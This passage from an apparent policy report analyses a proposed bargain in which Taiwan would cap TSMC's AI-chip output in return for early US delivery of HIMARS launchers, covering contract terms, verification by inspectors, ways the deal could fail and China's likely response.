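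Rivalry over chips made Washington less willing to share weapons technology with Japan, but a bargain to cap chip output would depend on Washington sharing more of it. More recently, the United States obtained Dutch export controls on lithography machines mainly through diplomacy and its own export rules.

### The demand for half of America's chips

American officials came closer to linking chips with Taiwan's defence in September 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview that he had proposed a "50-50" split to Taiwan, under which the United States would make half of the chips it needs. He argued that the United States would struggle to protect Taiwan while it depended on the island for nearly all of its advanced chips, and would be better able to act with its own supply.

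Lutnick presented the move as a way to help the United States defend Taiwan, which made the chips sound like something Taiwan would trade for protection. Trump had already said that Taiwan should pay for its defence. Lutnick did not name any weapons that Taiwan would gain by agreeing or lose by refusing.

Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the idea on 1 October, saying her negotiators had never agreed to such a split and would not do so. Eric Chu, then chairman of the opposition Kuomintang, also condemned it. The government and the opposition thus agreed on chips while preparing to fight over the defence budget.

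In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement without a 50 percent target. Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. In return, Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent and let companies that build in the United States avoid some chip tariffs. The American goal of meeting 40 percent of domestic demand remained contentious. In February Taiwan called moving 40 percent of its chip capacity "impossible", according to a Reuters report that the Stimson Center cites.

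Tariffs therefore seem to have contributed most to the agreement. Commercial interest also helped, since TSMC's main customers are American and it already planned to invest $165 billion in Arizona. The security argument may even have made agreement harder by reviving fears about the silicon shield.

A company loses far less money by moving production than by capping it. Suppose making chips in Arizona adds costs equal to 10 percent of their sales value. If TSMC moved half of its expected $54 billion AI business there in 2027, it would lose about $2.7 billion in profit. Cutting AI chip output to half its 2026 level would cost it $22 billion. Taiwan refused a fixed split of production with the United States that would have let TSMC keep almost all of its income, which suggests a cap would meet even stronger resistance.

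For Taiwan as a whole, the comparison between relocating production and capping it is closer. Relocation moves jobs and factories off the island and reduces Taiwan's share of world production, which an equal cap on every producer would not do. Taiwanese leaders who worry mainly about the silicon shield might prefer an equal cap to another round of factories in Arizona.

However, the 2026 agreement has made a cap more awkward to propose, because some of the promised investment will pay for American fabs that a cap could leave partly idle. TSMC would want to know who would cover their cost.

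## Writing and monitoring the exchange

The United Arab Emirates established relations with Israel before it had its F-35s, and it never got them. An ally that accepted a chip output cap in return for weapons would run a similar risk. TSMC can cut its output of AI chips within months, while a missile ordered on the same day could take three years to arrive. If Taiwan froze output in January 2027 and had to wait for newly built weapons, TSMC would lose about $100 billion in profit by the end of 2029, and Taiwan might have received almost none of the weapons by then.

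The ordinary sales contract would not protect Taiwan. *Figure C5.F4. Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*, from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs Foreign Military Sales, commits the United States only to its "best efforts" on price and delivery date. The United States must cover its suppliers' termination costs if it cancels a sale, but it may instead stop delivering, which does not count as cancellation. The buyer must keep paying, usually 90 days ahead, even if nobody warned it of a delay, and it may not take a dispute to a tribunal or other third party.

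A chip bargain would therefore need its own agreement alongside the sales contract, with its own dates and remedies. No court is likely to enforce that agreement either, so each government's main protection would be its ability to stop honoring its side.

### What each side can take back

Washington keeps control of anything it supplies on an ongoing basis. The Pentagon can move an ally down the delivery queue, the State Department can suspend an export licence, and both can hold back spare parts and software. Washington can't recover a missile that has reached Taiwan, but the missile's launcher will need American parts for decades.

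TSMC can restart an idle production line fairly quickly, though a wafer takes three months or more to pass through an advanced fab. Replacing a cancelled fab would take years, because a new one has to be built and equipped. Lost customers would also be slow to return, because a chip designer that moved to Samsung or Intel would have to redesign its chip for the new factory and then redesign it again to come back.

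Taiwan would therefore do better to limit output from its existing lines and let TSMC keep constructing the buildings for new ones, without installing the machines. The machines are most of the cost of a fab, and finished buildings would let TSMC expand sooner if Washington broke its word. Other governments relying on the cap would dislike this, because the buildings would also make it easier for Taiwan to abandon the cap for reasons of its own.

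### A sample exchange

Suppose Taiwan froze its AI chip output at the 2026 level for three years, under a cap that also bound the other producers. In return, the United States would deliver 70 of the 82 HIMARS rocket launchers in Taiwan's latest order several years ahead of schedule. The order is due for completion in December 2032. The early launchers would come from American units, which would later receive the new ones built for Taiwan. The standard terms already let the Pentagon fill an order from its own stocks. The contract is worth $3.92 billion, or just under $50 million for each launcher with its rockets and missiles.

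The table assumes the cap starts in January 2027, which is unrealistically soon but fits the estimates of TSMC's growth. It counts only the tax Taiwan's government would lose, at 17.5 percent of TSMC's lost profit. It values the launchers using the generous war-risk assumption, under which equipment is worth one and a half times its price for every year Taiwan has it early.

| Six months ending | TSMC profit lost | Tax lost | Launchers delivered | Value of early delivery |
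|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion | 2 | $0.8 billion |
| December 2027 | $7.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 4 | $1.5 billion |
| June 2028 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 7 | $2.4 billion |
| December 2028 | $18.3 billion | $3.2 billion | 11 | $3.3 billion |
| June 2029 | $25.6 billion | $4.5 billion | 18 | $4.7 billion |
| December 2029 | $34.7 billion | $6.1 billion | 28 | $6.3 billion |
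| Total | $103 billion | $18 billion | 70 | $19 billion |

The deliveries grow because the freeze costs Taiwan more each time, as TSMC falls further behind the sales it would otherwise have made. If Washington instead sent about 12 launchers every six months, the last two deliveries would be worth less to Taiwan than the tax revenue it gave up for them, so Taiwan would do best to leave the agreement after two years.

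The benefits of even the growing schedule barely exceed its costs. By the service-life method, the 70 launchers are worth about $630 million, a small fraction of the lost tax. The table also leaves out the $85 billion that TSMC's shareholders would lose after tax. Only higher chip prices could plausibly make up that loss.

Inspectors would add up the computing power of all the AI chips leaving the packaging plants of TSMC and its subcontractors. If they counted only chips, TSMC could stay under the limit by making fewer, more powerful ones. They would also have to count the wafers TSMC starts, since it could otherwise store unpackaged chips and finish them when the cap ended.

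The inspectors could come from all the countries under the cap, and could also track the finished chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose. The necessary technology need not be ready at the start, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that physical access can often substitute for it. The paper also recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes, which could uncover a packaging line that TSMC had not declared.

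A launcher should count as delivered only when Taiwan's army has it on the island, with rockets, spare parts and a trained crew, and has fired it successfully. The usual definition is much looser, because ownership normally passes at the American factory or depot and the buyer accepts shipping documents as proof. By that standard, the two F-16s that spent most of September in Hawaii had probably already been delivered.

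Counting the weapons delivered is more reliable than relying on published timetables. O'Connor and colleagues relied on a timetable when they wrongly removed the Stingers from their backlog. American officials already have the right to inspect and inventory the weapons they sell. They and Taiwan's defence ministry could confirm the number of launchers during those inspections.

If Washington failed to deliver launchers on schedule, it would have 60 days to supply them or an agreed substitute. After that, the production cap would lapse until they arrived. Taiwan could build this into its own rules by issuing the cap as a six-month order that expires unless the government certifies the delivery. If TSMC exceeded the cap, it would have to make that much less in the next six months, and Washington would withhold the next launchers until inspectors had confirmed the reduction. Taiwan would keep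 the launchers it had already received.

### If deliveries slip by a year

If every launcher arrived a year late and Taiwan still kept the cap for all three years, the launchers would be worth about $14 billion instead of $19 billion. The lost tax would still be $18 billion, so Taiwan would lose about $4 billion instead of gaining $1 billion.

Taiwan could avoid most of that loss by letting the cap lapse once June 2027 passed without the first two launchers. By then it would have given up $0.7 billion in tax. Keeping the cap for another year would cost it $3.6 billion more and bring it only two launchers worth about $0.7 billion, so its best choice would be to leave.

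Restarting the cap would then be harder. By mid-2028 TSMC would be selling more than twice as many AI chips as in 2026, so returning to the 2026 level would mean cancelling orders. It would also cost Taiwan's government $3.2 billion in tax over the next six months. To make that worthwhile, Washington would have to deliver 11 launchers by December 2028, compared with only four in the second step of the original schedule.

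The sample also works only if Taiwan is confident that the weapons will arrive. If a failed delivery left Taiwan with nothing for that step, it would have to be at least 87 percent sure of the first delivery and more than 90 percent sure of each of the others. Taiwan is unlikely to be that confident after its long wait for the F-16s.

Washington could remove much of the doubt by lending Taiwan the launchers before the cap began and transferring ownership in batches. The risk would then pass to Washington, which might find it politically impossible to demand the launchers back from an island under threat.

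### Choices in the design

Weapons already in stock suit a three-year exchange much better than new production. A Tomahawk that takes 34 months to build would arrive two months before the cap expired, even if the Pentagon signed the contract on the first day. But new weapons have a full service life, and buying them does not leave American units short. The rockets in the sample could be harder to spare than the launchers, since American forces have been firing such rockets at Iran.

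The United States can give away surplus equipment, but DSCA requires the contract to state that it comes "as is, where is", which generally leaves the recipient to collect and repair it. When the Pentagon sells stock as serviceable, it must repair or replace anything that was already defective. Early steps should therefore use serviceable stock. The United States should order new weapons at the outset, to deliver in later steps or to replace what American units gave up.

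Overdue weapons have some practical advantages over extra ones. Taiwan has already chosen them, Congress has already reviewed them, and Beijing would not be facing a new sale. But Taiwan would see a condition on their delivery as a ransom. Extra weapons avoid that problem. Taiwan plans to acquire 2,621 Stingers, for example, and O’Connor and colleagues think existing sales cover only 500. Washington has not promised the remaining 2,121, so they would be a real inducement. But Washington would have to notify Congress of a new sale, and Beijing would probably object. Speeding up orders that are not yet late, as the sample does, is a reasonable compromise.

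Negotiating with all four allies together would reassure each that the others would not take its customers. Samsung gained from Japan's memory-chip cuts in 1987 because the US-Japan chip agreement did not cover it. Separate bargains would be quicker, since the Netherlands could sign without waiting for Taiwan's legislature, and each ally could ask for the weapons it wanted. They would also avoid a formal treaty with Taiwan, which none of the other governments recognises as a state. Washington could combine the two approaches by using one production formula for everyone and a separate weapons agreement with each ally. The agreements would take effect only when producers of, say, 90 percent of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory had accepted.

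Governments could also announce the weapons and the cap separately and deny any connection. Taiwan's president could then present the launchers as ordinary defence cooperation and the cap as AI policy, which would be easier to defend at home. A hidden link worked in 1962, when President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement that took Soviet missiles out of Cuba. He removed them within months.

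Six deliveries timed to six production reports would be much harder to hide. US law also requires the administration to send Congress the text of international agreements. If both governments denied the link, Taiwan could not publicly cite a late delivery as its reason for making more chips. An open link would be embarrassing, but it would make clear what each side owed the other.

### How the exchange could fail

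| Failure | Early sign | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A new war diverts American stock | Later delivery dates in Pentagon budget documents | Substitutes agreed in advance |
| Congress or a new president reverses the offer | A restriction in a draft spending bill, or a candidate's promise to end the exchange | More deliveries before the change of government |
| The buyer's legislature refuses to pay | A missed deposit | No cap until the legislature has approved the money |
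| One ally holds out for more | Its chipmakers order extra machines while its negotiators delay | Better terms for allies that sign early |
| Other countries ask for the same price | Requests that cite the exchange | Weapons only for a measured cut in output |

Allies can't rely on Washington to tell them about a diversion. In May, Taiwan said it had not heard of any delay to its arms package, as Blanchard and Lee reported. Budget documents can reveal more. Cancian and Park spotted the apparent change in the THAAD queue by comparing successive editions, and an ally could do the same every year for any weapon it was expecting. It would need to allow for ordinary production problems, which also change delivery dates.

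A weakness of the sample is that 46 of the 70 launchers are due after the next president takes office in January 2029. Washington could deliver more of them earlier, but Taiwan would then have less reason to keep the cap in 2029, when the cap would cost the most.

Taiwan could also fail to fund its purchase. If a buyer signs a contract but does not send the initial deposit before the offer expires, the price and delivery date can change, and the American agency handling the sale may cancel it, according to DSCA. A legislature's reluctance to spend can also do diplomatic harm. After Taiwan's lawmakers approved a smaller defence budget in May than the government wanted, a senior Taiwanese security official worried that Beijing would cite the vote to persuade Trump to reduce arms support, according to ARY News' *Ahead of Trump-Xi summit, China warns on US arms sales to Taiwan*. If the lawmakers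 later refused to pay for the launchers, Taiwan might not get the weapons despite having already given up tax revenue.

A rule that the cap starts only when most producers have joined would protect the allies that sign early, but it would also give more bargaining power to the last ally needed. South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so it could demand a lot in return for joining. The Dutch government might be the first to notice preparations for a large expansion, because SK Hynix or Samsung would have to order EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML. Orders alone would not prove bad faith, since both companies are already expanding.

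Countries outside the original four could also make a claim. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors inside ASML's machines, and Berlin might ask for weapons in return for limiting their supply. Washington could refuse if the Dutch cap already limited the number of machines. It would have more trouble refusing an ally like Australia, which could argue that supplying weapons in return for chip limits had delayed its own missiles.

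### China's objection

A worldwide cap would need China's agreement, because otherwise Chinese chipmakers could expand while the others held back. Arming Taiwan could make that agreement impossible. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that in July 2024 China put off further nuclear arms-control talks with the United States and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. The sales announced since the previous round of talks totaled only about $1 billion and were mostly electronics, spare parts and drones. The launchers in the sample are worth more than three times as much, and each batch would give China another occasion to leave the talks.

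Beijing's more recent behaviour is harder to interpret. In September 2026 it agreed with Washington on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, although Taiwan still had about $30 billion of American weapons on order. In November, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). China may therefore tolerate the delivery of existing orders. But Trump was holding back the $14 billion package throughout, so its cooperation may have depended on the hold.

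According to *The art of the deal* (Sim, 2026), Beijing pressed Washington at the May summit to stop increasing its arms sales to Taiwan, so small batches from an existing order might provoke it less than another record package. Beijing would probably react more strongly to a public statement that the weapons were provided in exchange for a chip agreement it was being asked to join.

Washington could avoid much of this conflict by offering weapons only to Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China did protest when the United States moved to deploy Typhon missile launchers in Japan, with the same arguments it had used against THAAD in South Korea a decade earlier, according to The Strategist's *The missile gap problem* (2026). It punished South Korean businesses after the THAAD decision. But it does not claim either country as its territory, and it has kept negotiating with Washington while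 both bought American missiles.

The Strategist goes further and argues that new missiles can bring China to the negotiating table, as NATO's deployments in the 1980s helped produce a treaty with the Soviet Union. That treaty limited the missiles themselves, so it is weak evidence that missiles in Japan would persuade Beijing to limit chips. The better argument for leaving Taiwan out of the weapons offer is that Beijing would have less reason to refuse the cap. Washington would still need Taiwan's consent and would have to offer something else in return, perhaps lower tariffs or money for the workers and suppliers who lost business.
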